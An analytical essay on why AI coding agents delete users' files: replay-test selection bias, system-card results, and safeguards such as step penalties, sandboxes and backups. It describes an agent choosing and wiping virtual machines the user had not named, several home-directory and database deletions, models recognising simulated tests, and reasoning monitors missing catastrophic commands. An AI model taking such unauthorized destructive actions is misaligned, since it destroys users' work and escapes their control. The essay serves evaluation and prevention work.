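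The replay rates are far above 0.8% mainly because of how Anthropic chose the starting points. Let *p* be the chance that a model acts destructively at a given point in its work. Its ordinary rate is the average of *p* over all points, 𝔼[*p*]. The replay includes only points where something destructive did happen, so a point with a high *p* is more likely to be in it. If a model replays its own sessions, its expected rate is

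$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]}=\mathbb{E}[p]+\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\mathbb{E}[p]}$$

where Var(*p*) is the variance of *p*. The more the danger is concentrated in a few situations, the further the replay rate rises above the ordinary one.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model reaches 1,000 points, and the chance of a destructive action is 1% at 990 of them and 50% at the other ten. The same model would have an ordinary rate of about 1.5% and a replay rate of about 17%.

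The choice of recordings can also make one model look safer than another. Suppose a second model has the same chances, but its ten dangerous points are different. On the first model's sessions, it would act destructively only about 1.3% of the time, and the first model would look just as good on the second model's sessions. Anthropic used recordings from both models to guard against this, and found that the size of the gap depended heavily on which model's recordings were used. Mythos Preview did better on both sets, which is fairly good evidence that it is more careful. But some of its recordings came from earlier versions, whose dangerous points may differ, so the evidence is weaker than if they had all come from the final version.

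The first test also follows the agent through a task, while the replay judges one action and includes borderline cases. A model may recognise the first test as a simulation and behave better because of it, which would make its score too high. In a separate external test described in the card, Mythos Preview distinguished real sessions from imitations with 78% accuracy when asked to.

Anthropic's later results don't show steady progress. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, rates Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment overall. Mythos 5 still sometimes acts destructively to reach a user's goal.

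### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published a week before Sottiaux explained the deletions, includes results from the test in which an agent must finish a task without overwriting a user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, avoided overwriting them in 83% of cases, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. Each model both avoided overwriting and solved the task in only 44% of cases. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, avoided overwriting in 73% of cases and did both in 32%.

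For earlier models, OpenAI had added cautious instructions to the prompt. It trained GPT-5.6 to work without them, so the drop from 88% to 83% reflects changes to both the model and the prompt. The test also covers changes to the user's work within the task, but not cleanup commands that reach the home directory. A good score was therefore little evidence of whether the model would cause the accident users soon reported.

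OpenAI ran a test similar to Anthropic's replay, but didn't select sessions based on whether they involved a destructive act. It took the beginnings of internal coding sessions, had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue them with simulated tools, and graded each final turn for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. Monitoring of real internal use showed a similar increase.

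The simulation was fairly realistic. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real session out of a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, while guessing at random would give 50%. OpenAI suspects that the increase comes partly from greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use widely. It warns that internal rates don't directly predict what happens to outside users.

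### Wrong plan or wrong command?

In one case from OpenAI's monitoring, very different from the HOME accidents, a user allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead without asking, stopped their active processes and force-removed working folders. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost.

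This was a failure of judgement, because the commands did what the agent had planned and the plan was unacceptable. The GPT-5.6 users lost their files through a failure of execution, in which the plan is fine but the command does something else. Deleting a temporary folder is ordinary tidying, but a variable in the command pointed to the wrong place. Persistence, which the system card warns about, explains what happened to the virtual machines better than it explains these deletions, although The Decoder connects the deletions with that warning.

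An agent could destroy files with a command it never chose to run. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an accident on Windows in which Codex put a data file where the Bash shell expected a program, so Bash read the file as a list of commands. The file began with Codex's own instructions, which included examples of forbidden commands in backticks. One example told the model never to delete the home directory, and because Bash executes text in backticks, it ran the command in that example. This is a single unconfirmed account.

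In the bug report *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a user describes a cleanup that should have removed a small test folder but apparently deleted the whole workspace. The user suspects the folder's name got lost as the command passed from one shell to another. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, another user reports losing about 700 GB from the C: drive after asking Codex to remove unneeded files from a project.

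| Accident | What the agent was trying to delete | What it deleted | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Virtual machines** | Machines 5, 6 and 7, which the user hadn't named | Working folders on those machines | Judgement |
| **GPT-5.6 in Codex** | A temporary folder | The home directory | Execution |
| **Claude Code on a Mac** | Probably three project folders | Most of the home directory | Execution |
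| **Data file run as a script** | Nothing | The home directory | Execution |
| **Windows cleanup** | A small test folder | The workspace | Execution |
| **C: drive** | Unneeded project files | Much of the drive | Unclear |
| **PocketOS** | Unknown | The production database and its backups | Unclear |

The table can't show which kind is more common, because a wiped home directory is easy to notice and newsworthy, while a user may never discover that an agent removed something it shouldn't have.

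### What could a step penalty have prevented?

A step penalty works well for the virtual machine case. The user had named three machines and the agent chose three others, so a grader can score the call by comparing the two lists, using only information that was in the record before the agent made the call. Developers can also build many similar training tasks in which the named item is missing.

Models may already represent much of what they need for such decisions. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity indicates that the model represents destructive actions as transgressive while it takes them. If so, it mainly lacks a strong enough reason to stop, which a penalty can supply. hugobowne describes experiments in which Anthropic directly changed Mythos Preview's internal activity. Strengthening patterns linked to calm made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions,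 while strengthening patterns linked to caution had the opposite effect. A reward that penalizes every extra step could therefore increase destructive actions if it also shortens deliberation.

Recorded accidents could also partly solve the problem of rare harms, which groups of eight rollouts usually miss. At a replay point where the model acts destructively 20% of the time, about 83% of groups of eight contain both a destructive and a harmless action. A developer could train on such points, as long as the actions run in a resettable copy or don't run at all.

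Execution failures are harder to train away. The penalty has to discourage the habit that made the mistake possible, such as reusing HOME or deleting a path without printing it first. The training environment also has to detect the damage, but the home directory in a disposable container may hold nothing the task needs. Planting files there and lowering the reward if they disappear would fix this case, but it wouldn't help with the folder name lost between two Windows shells if all the training ran on Linux.

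A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can also miss destructive commands. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol describes planned deletions more openly than GPT-5.5, which makes them easier to detect. But when the agent plans to clean up a temporary folder, its reasoning looks harmless even if the command is catastrophic.

### Permissions, delays and backups

When a slip is rare but very harmful, limiting the damage can be worth more than making the agent somewhat more careful. Suppose one cleanup in 10,000 deletes the home directory, a loss of 8,000 on a scale where a finished task is worth 1. The expected loss is 0.8 per cleanup. Training that halves the number of slips reduces it to 0.4. If a backup limits the loss from each slip to the time spent restoring files, valued at 8, the expected loss falls to 0.0008.

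A sandbox that lets the agent write only to its workspace would have stopped most of the home-directory deletions, whatever the agent had planned. For folders under version control, OpenAI recommends a mode that allows changes to the workspace and asks for approval beyond it, and for other folders, read-only access. These limits only protect users who leave them on. The user who lost the C: drive accepts part of the blame and warns others about giving Codex full access.

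A sandbox doesn't protect the workspace, which is where the Windows cleanup did its damage. Version control can restore files the user has committed there, but not uncommitted work. The program would have to save a copy before each deletion to protect that work.

Checking a deletion's target can catch a slip, but not a bad plan. If the program works out the full path first, it can detect that "the temporary folder" is really the home directory. The same check could have allowed the deletion of virtual machine 6, because that machine existed and the agent had deliberately chosen it. Limiting the agent's delete permission to machines 1, 2 and 3 would have blocked that deletion.

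PocketOS needed a safeguard at its cloud provider, Railway. If Railway had kept the deleted database for a few days before erasing it, Crane could have cancelled the deletion. Backups help only if the agent's credentials can't delete them, and Crane says one call deleted both the database and the backups. Delays can also help with messages. For example, a program can hold an email for ten minutes before sending it.

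These protections also change how large the penalty should be, because a deletion that someone can easily reverse does less harm. A developer who trains an agent with a smaller penalty has to be sure that the backup exists wherever the agent later works. Otherwise the agent will have learned to treat deletions as minor in a place where they are permanent.
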